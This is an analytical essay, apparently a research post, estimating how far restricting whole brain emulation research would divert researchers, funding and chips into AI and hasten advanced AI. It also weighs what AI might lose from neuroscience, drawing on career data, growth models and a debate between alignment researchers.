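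Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on how similar the topic was to their past work than on the money offered. Those in the top 1% for similarity to a call were much more likely to apply, an effect roughly 100 times as large as that of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). The NIH would have to offer about four times as much funding to get a scientist to take up work one standard deviation less similar to their own. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the extra funding as $1 million a year.

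One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next step. A trial of a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, and the scientist would need the fourfold increase to prefer it. Moving from neuroscience to machine learning is a much bigger change. Myers attributes the difficulty of switching to laboratory equipment, which often costs more than $100,000 apiece, and to specialised knowledge and preferences that scientists don't easily give up.

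Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, an account of the working paper, notes that many of the redirected scientists returned to their earlier interests once the grant ended. If emulation researchers behaved the same way, a temporary ban would divert some of them only while it lasted.

These results can't be applied directly to a ban, because the scientists in Myers's data could ignore a call and continue their existing work, which a ban would prevent. The findings are more useful for predicting where displaced people would go, which is to the nearest permitted topic. A microscopist would move to another kind of tissue, and someone who models a whole fly brain would probably model part of one. Myers also studied research grants, which pay for staff and equipment, whereas an AI company can raise the scientist's own pay. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the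 "AI Brain Drain"* mentions that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years. Hardly any emulation researcher could expect an offer like that, but even a much smaller raise would tempt a postdoc.

Scientists who change fields tend to produce less influential work for a while. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they measured how far the researchers had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the researchers had cited before. About 7.4% of papers by researchers who had moved least were among the most-cited 5%, compared with 2.2% of papers by those who had moved furthest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

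*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) shows that applicants who switch discipline are at a disadvantage as early as doctoral admissions, before they have built a reputation they could lose. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to have an exceptional impact. A reference from somebody who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive. Emulation modellers who have worked with Google's connectomics group could easily get such a reference, while a zebrafish physiologist might know nobody in machine learning.

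All of this evidence comes from universities, and companies don't hire engineers based on citations. The evidence is therefore a good reason to expect few people to move into academic machine learning, but a weaker reason to expect few to move into AI companies. It also suggests that people who move would at first achieve less than the researchers already there, which would lower *e*, the effect per person, without changing *d*.

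### Neuroscientists already moving into AI

Nobody appears to have measured what fraction of people with neuroscience doctorates go into AI. The closest attempt, *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* (Ullrich, Ogawa and Jones-London, 2024), covers 781 American neuroscientists who had finished their training. Its survey divided jobs into research-focused academic jobs, teaching-focused academic jobs, research outside universities, and other science-related work such as policy or communication, so an AI researcher at Google would have fallen into the same category as a chemist at a drug company. The analysis also left out people who worked outside science, and some software engineers may have placed themselves in that group. The survey dates from 2017, before the hiring that followed the success of chatbots. Respondents who cared most about pay were less likely to be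 in academia, which suggests that high salaries at AI companies would attract some of them.

Luppi and colleagues asked about expectations instead. Only 18% of their respondents would choose a career purely in industry, but 39% expected to be in one within five to ten years. Of the 30 respondents most focused on neuroscience, only one preferred industry. "Industry" also includes drug companies and medical device makers, and a survey of people who already work with AI overstates the interest of neuroscientists in general. Emulation modellers resemble the sample more than most neuroscientists do, and it seems reasonable to guess that about a quarter of them would end up in AI within several years even without restrictions.

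The pressure to leave universities was already strong in 2025. Jones cites an estimate that the American government had cut $323 million in NIH neuroscience grants by June 2025. That is more than three times the highest estimate of a year's spending on dedicated emulation, although grants often run for several years. Jones also quotes Matthew Law, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that AI companies were recruiting more widely because they were running out of conventional AI developers.

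If many people would leave the field even without a rule, the diversion share is smaller, because fewer people remain for the rule to move. Some of those it does move would only be changing jobs earlier. If a ban makes a modeller join an AI company in 2028 instead of 2032, it adds four years of work to AI rather than a whole career.

### How funders would respond

Public agencies would move very little of their emulation money to machine learning. The NIH has to fund research that bears on health, so money from a rejected emulation proposal would go to the next-best medical or neuroscience proposal. The NIH would easily find one, since its funding for neuroscience-related projects more than doubled between 2008 and 2024 and an emulation budget is tiny by comparison. A general science agency has more freedom to favour AI, but it usually divides its money among disciplines before it reads applications.

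Donors are harder to predict. Some give to emulation because they hope to preserve their own minds, and others because they think it is a safer route to advanced AI. Machine learning would satisfy neither group, so many would stop giving or give to laboratories in other countries. Donors who want safer AI might fund alignment research instead, which doesn't count as diversion. A few might invest in brain-inspired AI as the closest substitute.

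Investors who want a profit are the most likely to switch to AI. Those who back an emulation start-up could have backed an AI company instead, so they presumably consider emulation a better bet or a useful hedge. If a rule stopped them from investing in emulation, much of their money would probably go to AI companies, because venture investors are so interested in AI.

AI companies would not necessarily have that much more to spend. A start-up usually decides roughly how much to raise and then picks its investors. If a former backer of emulation joins the funding round, another investor may have to put their money elsewhere. Total AI funding increases only if the company raises more than it otherwise would, or if a company that would have raised nothing now succeeds.

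Flourish, a start-up founded in 2025, shows how much money brain-inspired AI can attract while emulation is unrestricted. It raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos put in about a fifth. The full $500 million would pay for all dedicated emulation research for at least five years, or for 50 years if the lowest estimate of the field's budget is right.

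Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power than today's language models. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, written before its funding round closed, describes a team of neuroscientists and AI researchers who study how neurons connect and look for principles to build into software. Flourish had no commercial product then and was seeking about $500 million. It went on to raise that amount, so one more willing investor might well have changed who owned the company rather than how much it had to spend.

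Flourish also plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, the main tool of connectomics, so it could hire people whose wet-lab skills would be useless at OpenAI. One of its founders, Thomas Reardon, has made a similar move. After a doctorate in neuroscience, he went to a start-up that reads nerve signals at the wrist, joined Meta when it bought the start-up, and now works on AI.

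The example gives reasons both to lower and to raise the estimate. If companies like Flourish are already hiring connectomics specialists, some of the people who joined them after a ban would have joined anyway, so *d* should be lower. But these companies also offer displaced researchers jobs that use their expertise, which makes a move into AI more likely than it was a few years ago. The second effect is probably stronger for wet-lab staff, who previously had almost no job options in AI. The first probably matters more for programmers, who could already find jobs at any AI company.

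### Computing power

The share of computing power that moves to machine learning is likely to be higher than the share of money or people, because chips would start new work within days, while a person might need a year or more to retrain. If a start-up stops renting chips from a cloud company, the next customer may well be an AI company. A university's chips would stay on campus, where physicists, climate scientists and machine learning students would share them.

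A ban on running emulations would free only the chips used for simulation, not the larger number used to trace neurons in microscope images. A moratorium on dedicated emulation work would free at most the 600 chips in the earlier estimate.

### Low, central and high estimates

The percentages below are judgements, because no study has examined an actual ban on emulation and the evidence on careers and funding only narrows the range. "Moratorium" means a stop to all work aimed specifically at emulation.

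| What the rule blocks | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, under a moratorium | 5% | 15% | 55% |
| People, under a ban on running emulations | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| People, under a moratorium | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| Computing power, under either rule | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The central estimate for money assumes that governments provide 60% of emulation's funding, as they do for neuroscience, and that donors and investors provide 20% each. If the rule moves 5% of the public money, 10% of the donations and 50% of the investment into AI, the total is 15%. The low estimate uses the same mix of funders but moves none of the public money, 5% of the donations and 20% of the investment, assuming that investors would mostly displace one another. Its total is 5%. The high estimate assumes that a few large investments have raised investors' share of the funding to 60%, with governments and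 donors providing 20% each. If 10% of the public money, 30% of the donations and 80% of the investment move, the total is about 55%.

The estimates for people depend mostly on the modellers and programmers. In the central case, 50% of them go into AI after a ban, but 25% would have gone anyway, so the additional share is 25%. In the low case, 30% go into AI and 20% would have gone anyway, so the additional share is 10%. Most of the other 70% find permitted modelling work or move abroad. In the high case, the ban is worldwide and AI employers are eager to hire, so 70% go into AI. Only 10% would have gone without the ban, so the additional share is 60%. For wet-lab staff, the additional share is 0% in the low case, 5% in the central case and 10% in the high case. A moratorium that affected equal numbers of both groups would therefore divert 5%, 15% or 35% of the people affected.

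A moratorium would therefore send few more people into AI than a ban on running emulations. Under the central estimates, the ban would divert about 12 to 60 of the 50 to 250 people it affected. The moratorium would affect twice as many people but divert only 15 to 75, because most of the additional researchers have laboratory skills. A rule that also stopped connectomics and simulation would affect 1,000 to 5,000 people. If a quarter of them write software, about 10% would move to AI, or 100 to 500 people.

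For chips, the low estimate applies if the field mostly uses university machines, and the high one applies if it rents from cloud companies whose other customers are largely in AI. The central figure of 50% is for a mixture of the two.

If the central shares are right, a moratorium on dedicated work would move $1.5–15 million a year, 15 to 75 people and 30 to 300 chips into AI. The high shares and the largest estimates of the field's size give $55 million a year, 175 people and 540 chips. Much of the money pays for the people and chips, so adding the three effects on AI together would count some of them twice.

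## How much sooner would advanced AI arrive?

A few dozen extra researchers and a few million dollars a year would make AI research less than 1% larger. The time this saves depends on how fast the field is already growing. If the field doubles every year, an extra 1% saves about five days, because the field would have grown that much in five days anyway. If it grew by 3% a year, the same 1% would save about four months.

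### From extra research to time saved

Suppose AI research grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that in *t* years it will be e^(*gt*) times its present size. If a restriction on emulation adds a constant fraction *f*, the size becomes (1 + *f*) × e^(*gt*). Research then reaches any given size sooner, and the time saved is however long the field would have taken to grow by a factor of 1 + *f* on its own. Setting e^(*g* × shift) equal to 1 + *f* and taking logarithms gives:

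timeline shift = ln(1 + *f*) / *g*

The continuous growth rate *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so it is 0.69 for a field that doubles every year and 1.10 for one that triples. When *f* is small, ln(1 + *f*) is almost equal to *f*, so halving the extra research roughly halves the time saved. Doubling *g* also halves the time saved.

The formula assumes that AI reaches a given level when the current amount of research reaches a given size. If progress depends instead on the total of all past research, the lead starts at zero and grows gradually. In a field that doubles every year, the lead reaches seven eighths of the formula's value after three years, so the formula slightly overstates the effect on AI that is only a few years away.

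If the world spends $150 billion a year on AI research and that spending doubles every year, moving $50 million a year from emulation into AI research would add 0.033%. Dividing that by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, shows that advanced AI would arrive 0.00048 years sooner, or about four hours. On the same assumptions, an extra $1 billion a year would bring it forward by three and a half days. The earlier illustration's figure of a month per billion dollars was far too high.

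Money pays for both researchers and computing power, and restricting brain emulation would increase AI's workforce by a much larger fraction than its supply of chips. A standard model of research effort is *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*), where *L* is labour, *C* is compute and *a* is the weight on labour. Doubling both labour and compute doubles effort, but if *a* is one third, doubling labour alone raises it by 26%.

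In logarithms, the powers become weights. Labour grows at rate *g_L* and compute at *g_C*, so effort grows at *a* *g_L* + (1 − *a*) *g_C*. If the restriction adds a fraction *f_L* to labour and *f_C* to compute, the time saved is:

timeline shift = [*a* ln(1 + *f_L*) + (1 − *a*) ln(1 + *f_C*)] / [*a* *g_L* + (1 − *a*) *g_C*]

Additional people alone would have the largest effect if labour were the only input, so that *a* is 1. In that case, if 500 people joined a workforce of 50,000 that grows 30% a year, *f_L* would be 1%. Dividing ln(1.01), or 0.00995, by the growth rate of ln(1.3), or 0.262, gives 0.038 years, so advanced AI would arrive about two weeks sooner.

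### How fast AI research is growing

Both examples assume slower growth than the leading labs have had. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that since late 2022 OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold (continuous growth rates of about 1.3 and 0.85). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the frontier labs together grew two- to threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a lower figure of 1.6-fold for OpenAI.

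Compute has grown faster than staff. Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chip performance per dollar has also improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a lab that triples its spending in a year can buy about 4.5 times as much computing power. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

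The central estimate below assumes that staff double and compute triples each year. Those rates are slightly below recent growth, which makes the estimated shift larger, but growth may soon slow. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their combined annualised revenue from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) leaves open whether such growth will continue or slow as the companies approach the size of the world's largest firms. Epoch AI adds that the top labs have been taking a growing share of the world's chips, which they cannot do for much longer. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as global chip production. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of at least 30%.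 If growth in AI research fell to 30% a year, any given addition of staff and compute would save more time.

### How much weight to give labour

A lab's budget can be used to estimate *a*, labour's weight in research effort. A lab that wanted the most progress for its money would hire researchers until an extra dollar spent on them bought as much progress as an extra dollar spent on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that *a* then equals labour's share of the research budget.

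Figures from Epoch AI allow a rough estimate of how three companies split their spending between staff and research computing. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, so staff made up 25% of the total. The share was 28% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and at most 41% at Anthropic, whose staff figure includes other costs. Ho and Whitfill estimated labour's share at 25% to 41%, with a central value of one third.

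Some models give labour more weight. Whitfill and colleagues give it two thirds, citing Ho and Whitfill, but they appear to have swapped the shares, because Ho and Whitfill give two thirds to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, attributes a labour weight of 0.55 to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

Labour's weight may also be below one third, because AI advances not only when researchers improve algorithms and data but also when labs train bigger models on more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that each source accounts for half of recent progress. If labour has a weight of one third in the software half and none in the other, its weight in overall AI progress is about one sixth. Using one third as the central value therefore favours the substitution argument.

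### An estimate with current figures

Under the central shares, a moratorium would move 15 to 75 people into AI. If 40 of them join the five leading labs, which together have about 10,000 researchers, *f_L* is 0.4%. For compute, 0.01% is a generous round figure, since the central estimates for the money and chips moved are about half that or less.

A 0.4% increase in labour, given a weight of one third, adds 0.133% to research effort. A 0.01% increase in compute, given a weight of two thirds, adds 0.007%. The total is 0.14%, nearly all of it from labour. Research effort grows at 0.96 a year, which is a third of labour's growth rate of 0.69 plus two thirds of compute's 1.10. Dividing 0.0014 by 0.96 gives 0.00145 years, so advanced AI would arrive about 13 hours sooner.

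The two weeks in the earlier example is an upper bound for a workforce of 50,000. It assumes that every dedicated emulation researcher moves into AI, that all of them are as productive as the people already there, and that chip supply never limits progress. If the workforce doubles each year instead of growing by 30%, the estimate falls to about five days. If labour also has a weight of one third and compute triples each year, it falls to about 30 hours.

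The estimate of 50,000 workers may be too high, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands. If all 500 joined a workforce of 10,000, they would increase it by 5%. With current growth rates and a labour weight of one third, advanced AI would then arrive about six days sooner.

### Do researchers or chips set the pace?

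The best attempt to answer this with data from AI companies gives two opposite results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the labs used more compute per employee. The size of that response gives the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A value above 1 means labs can compensate fairly well for a shortage of chips by adding researchers, while a value of zero means they need the two in fixed proportions.

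Whitfill and Wu's first model estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and chips, which suggests that they are good substitutes. Their second model accounted for the growing size of frontier models, since a lab may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about a larger model. Its estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Either result could be wrong, because the dataset has only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a very different split at OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

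Researchers disagree about what most limits AI progress. In *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress?*, an older set of interviews, five researchers from leading labs considered a 900-fold increase in research labour. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably become the bottleneck. But a participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called human time "a very key constraint on progress" today. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that compute already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

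This disagreement matters much more for a vast number of AI researchers than for 40 neuroscientists. In one formula from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because experiments would still need chips. But for a 0.4% increase in labour, that formula gives almost the same answer as the simple formula with the same labour weight, because shortages become severe only when one input grows far more than the other.

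The extreme cases also give fairly similar results. If labour were the only limit, 40 extra people would bring advanced AI forward by about two days. If chips were the only limit, the extra people would make no difference, and the small addition to compute would bring it forward by about 50 minutes. The second case may be closer to the truth than budget shares suggest, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A lab that can't buy all the chips it wants would gain more from another dollar's worth of chips than from another dollar spent on staff.

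A recent case at OpenAI supports the assumption that freed chips would soon be put to other uses. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models had fallen by 59%. According to OpenAI, about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. This was a switch between projects inside one company, so it is weak evidence about how a university would reuse its machines.

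### Newcomers and a growing field

Evidence on the pivot penalty suggests that people who change fields start at a disadvantage. If the 40 newcomers were a quarter as productive as the average AI researcher, the central estimate would fall from 13 hours to about 4. It would fall further if labs had a fixed number of research jobs. A neuroscientist who gets a job at Anthropic may take it from another good applicant, and then AI research gains only the difference in their productivity.

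The formula also assumes that *f* stays constant, so the number of people diverted has to grow as fast as AI research does. That could happen if emulation research was about to boom too. If the number stays at 40, their share soon shrinks. After three years they would have contributed 120 extra person-years of work, but a workforce that doubled annually would have grown from 10,000 to 80,000 and could do that work in about 13 hours. That would be the time saved even if labour were the only input, compared with nearly two days if the newcomers' share had stayed constant.

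### AI agents as researchers

AI agents now do much of the work that newcomers would do. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the staff's spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If a day of agent work counted as much as a day of human work, the workforce would be about four times as large, and 40 newcomers would again save only about 4 hours.

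However, newcomers would have agents too. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. If research is limited by the number of people who can direct agents, each newcomer also adds agent work, and the fraction doesn't shrink. If it is limited by the number of chips that can run agents, newcomers mostly compete with their colleagues for chips.

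AI's growing role also speeds up the whole field. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's progress on capabilities doubled in speed between October 2025 and October 2026. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative was redacted from the report, so outsiders can't check the figure properly. AI's share of the speed-up is also disputed. Barlark reports that METR credited AI with 80% of it, while a critic attributes 44% to AI and 36% to extra research compute. Whatever the cause, if progress is twice as fast, the same addition to research saves half as much time.

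A small head start could matter more if AI research began to accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the recent gain at about 9% per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. They think the survey overstates the speed-up, but that the gain per point is rising. Evidence on whether limited compute would stop such an acceleration is mixed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

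Self-sustaining acceleration would make AI improve much faster, but it would not lengthen the head start. Suppose AI reaches the point of doing all AI research without human help. If diverted researchers make that happen 13 hours sooner, everything that follows also happens 13 hours sooner. The capability gap between the two timelines could briefly become very large, because so much would happen in 13 hours, but the slower timeline would reach the same point 13 hours later.

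### A few exceptional people

An unusual researcher may have a much larger effect than the average one. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute grows fivefold, effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, and a 1% saving equals about 33 hours of progress. That is more than twice the central estimate of how much sooner advanced AI would arrive under a whole moratorium. One former emulation researcher who found something similar could therefore matter more than all the others combined. But the gain lasts only until somebody else would have made the same discovery, and labs compete hard to find such savings.

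Exceptional researchers are also valuable because they choose better experiments, a skill often called research taste. *TasteVal* (2026) measures it as a compute multiplier, based on how efficiently a researcher uses computing power. Claude Opus 5.0 scored higher with more computing power for reasoning. An enhanced version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the model's ordinary maximum setting, though the 95% confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. If labs can gain some research taste by buying more chips, a gifted newcomer is a little less valuable than before.

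If one of the 40 people did as much as 100 average researchers, the central estimate would rise from 13 hours to 43. To bring advanced AI forward by a month, the 40 would have to do the work of about 2,700 average researchers, or nearly 70 each. A few people in the history of AI may have contributed that much, but 40 emulation researchers are very unlikely to match them on average.

### Which input matters most

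Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values, which give a shift of 13 hours.

| Input | Central value | Lower-shift value | Shift | Higher-shift value | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' productivity relative to the average | 1 | 0.25 | 4 hours | 10 | 120 hours |
| People moved | 40 | 15 | 5 hours | 175 | 53 hours |
| AI research workforce | 10,000 | 50,000 | 3 hours | 5,000 | 25 hours |
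| Yearly growth of staff and compute | 2× and 3× | 3× and 5× | 9 hours | 1.3× for both | 47 hours |
| Weight on labour | 1/3 | 1/6 | 6 hours | 0.55 | 22 hours |
| Compute added | 0.01% | 0.001% | 12 hours | 0.1% | 18 hours |

How much sooner advanced AI would arrive depends most on how productive the people who move into other AI work are, and then on how many of them there are. The amount of money or compute that moves hardly matters, because even a tenfold increase in the added compute would bring the arrival forward by only about five more hours. AI's growth rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, since slower growth would increase the effect of a restriction even if no more people moved.

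If every input took the value that gives the smaller shift, advanced AI would arrive about seven minutes sooner. If the newcomers were of average productivity and every other input took the value that gives the larger shift, it would arrive about 27 days sooner. With those same inputs, it would arrive seven or eight months sooner only if all 175 newcomers were ten times as productive as the average AI researcher.

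## Would AI lose useful ideas from brain research?

Emulation researchers who moved to AI companies would probably bring advanced AI forward by hours or days. But their emulation research would stop, and AI developers could no longer borrow new findings from it. Losing these knowledge spillovers from brain research to AI would slow AI down, which would counteract the substitution effect and might even outweigh it.

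### Partial emulations before whole ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a programme aimed at whole brain emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first. Engineers could use a principle found in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, long before anyone could copy an entire brain. Bostrom saw this as a reason to hesitate before promoting emulation, because people might build brain-inspired AI without fully understanding how it worked, which would make it hard to control.

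*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the argument at much greater length. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, published it in 2026, after the start-up Flourish had raised its $500 million. Benson-Tilsen defines a true emulation as a program that behaves as a person would over long periods, including by learning and changing its mind. Such a program has to reproduce how neurons fire, how their connections change over minutes, and how gene activity inside them changes over hours. Some of these processes are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will probably master the easy ones years before the hard ones.

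In the meantime they will be able to build partial brain emulations. Benson-Tilsen defines these broadly, as anything that embodies some of what makes human brains powerful. A model of a single neuron that stayed very accurate over long periods would count, even though it could not speak or think.

A project that lacks data on some part of the brain can use machine learning to train a substitute until the whole system performs well. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would produce a mixture of human and alien parts, because it is easier to find a component that works than to find the one a human brain uses. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then behave less and less like one. It would be less trustworthy than a real copy of someone, and it would show AI companies how to turn brain data into better AI.

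Those companies would use such a discovery sooner than neuroscientists would. Benson-Tilsen sees a precedent in AI safety research, where people who wanted to make AI less dangerous published work that helped others make it more capable. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the emulation problem does harm, and only solving nearly all of it does good. A project that makes progress is far more likely to stop within that range than to get past it.

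Emulation researchers might try to keep their work secret, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that a project with so many people and years of work ahead could avoid leaks. They might try to copy a brain without understanding how it works, but anyone who can copy a whole cortex can also copy a piece of one. They could also leave out the brain's ability to learn and reproduce only its fast electrical signals. That would keep the most dangerous knowledge from spreading, but the emulation would stay accurate for seconds rather than hours, and Benson-Tilsen expects it to be about as useful as existing language models.

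One commenter replied that AI companies have no trouble improving their models, so a few ideas from emulation would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answered that people who want emulation as a route to safe AI must believe a human brain can do something important that AI can't yet. If they are right, an emulation project close to success would be putting that ability into a computer for the first time.

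This argument is a good answer to supporters of emulation, but it only applies to a project that gets close to succeeding. Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, but admits to forming these opinions recently and not being an expert on the brain. The emulation field spends at most $100 million a year and has not yet fully emulated a worm, so it may not get close enough before advanced AI is developed by other means.

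### Learning rules and innate drives

How much AI could borrow also depends on which part of the brain researchers study. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) asked which technologies people should speed up to help the arrival of superhuman AI go well. He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. Anyone who worked out that algorithm could use it to build powerful AI, so he hopes nobody reverse-engineers the cortex until later.

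Innate drives such as hunger, fear and loneliness come mainly from older structures deep in the brain. Byrnes calls these the "Steering Subsystem" and thinks they contain whatever allows people to be kind. AI developers don't need to understand these structures to make AI more capable, but they might need to understand them to design a good reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior during training. Byrnes expects connectomics to reveal more about these circuits than about the brain's learning algorithm, and so to help alignment more than capability.

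In a reply to Benson-Tilsen's post, Byrnes agreed that a project to create human emulations would probably do harm, but defended brain mapping. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, along with a detailed map of about a cubic millimetre of it. Mapping the rest of the cortex would add little, because a map shows connections at one moment and not how they change as the animal learns. The Steering Subsystem contains a few thousand groups of neurons with distinct jobs, and laboratories carefully describe only about ten of them a year, so describing them all at that rate would take centuries. Researchers could use a wiring diagram to decide which groups to study first.

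In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for public investment in connectomics. They point out that the existing maps of cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Meanwhile, AI companies train models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from people, which shape a model's behaviour but seem not to change its internal drives. The essay is not independent support for Byrnes, who played some role in creating it.

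Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, because a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and once somebody publishes it, an AI developer could build a model of a mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it. He also doubts that the map would help alignment much. Byrnes answered that the risk of speeding up AI is real but small enough to accept. Byrnes's view seems more plausible for now, because much of what an AI developer would want to know about the cortex is either already public or not visible in a wiring diagram.

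They disagree more about maps than about emulation, partly because Byrnes doesn't believe anyone can copy a brain without understanding it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes tentatively associates the opposite view with the economist Robin Hanson and Davidad, a researcher with a long-standing interest in emulation. Byrnes compares the problem to simulating an old video game transistor by transistor. Even the fastest computers can't run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time that way, though a cheap phone can run a program that follows the game's logic. If Byrnes is right, emulation researchers will have to discover how the cortex learns before they succeed, and AI developers will be able to read about it. If Hanson is right, AI developers might gain very little from emulation research until a working emulation exists.

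How many useful ideas AI lost would depend on what lawmakers restricted. A ban on running emulations would stop some modelling of the cortex, the part of brain research that AI could use most. A moratorium on all work dedicated to brain emulation would also stop some of the mapping that Byrnes wants for alignment.

### What machine learning has taken from neuroscience

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by LessWrong user djbinder, sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two owed it a lot: the artificial neural network, which the memo dates to 1958, and the convolutional network of 1989, which searches an image with many small feature detectors, somewhat as the visual cortex does.

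Five more innovations had a weak connection to neuroscience, meaning engineers or mathematicians would plausibly have come up with them anyway. The remaining 13 had no connection to it. They include backpropagation, the method by which networks learn from their errors, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Most of the borrowing happened long ago. Both strong cases date from before 1990. The most recent weak case is the attention mechanism of 2014, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. None of the seven innovations from 2015 onwards drew on neuroscience.

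Even the standard examples of AI borrowing from brain research look doubtful. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argued in 2024 that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Convolutional networks are the best case for brain research, but from the outset they relied on copying one detector to every position in an image, and a brain has no way of copying its connections like that. Temporal difference learning, in which a program improves its predictions of reward by comparing each one with the next, is a clearer example of Gershman's point. Richard Sutton developed it in 1988 from behavioural psychology and a branch of mathematics called dynamic programming. Nearly a decade later, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons signal much the same difference between predictions.

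AI now helps neuroscience a great deal, and more than neuroscience helps AI. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who both work on connectomics, expect AI to drive much of the field's further progress, including better simulations of neural circuits. Neuroscientists also use large AI models to predict how brains will respond to what an animal or person sees. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are divided on whether such models help anyone understand the brain. A restriction on emulation would not stop AI companies from making these tools, so neuroscience would continue to benefit from them.

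The table gives the idea of a neural network the same weight as Adam, a popular method for adjusting a network's settings during training, even though every other entry depends on neural networks and none strictly needs Adam. The memo's author also says that the appendices, including the table, are less polished than the rest and were mostly written by the AI model Claude. Still, most of the classifications seem reasonable, and it would take many errors to change the pattern since 2015.

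Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced very far. If researchers came to understand how the cortex learns, the past would be a poor guide to how much AI could gain. Byrnes shares some of this expectation. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. Flourish's investors are evidently betting on something similar. The historical record is therefore better evidence about the next few years than about a time when somebody is close to emulating a mouse brain.

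### How much AI gains from $100 million of brain research

Appendix A.5 of the memo uses this history to estimate how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent an extra $100 million on emulation. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the share of relevant neuroscience that $100 million would pay for.

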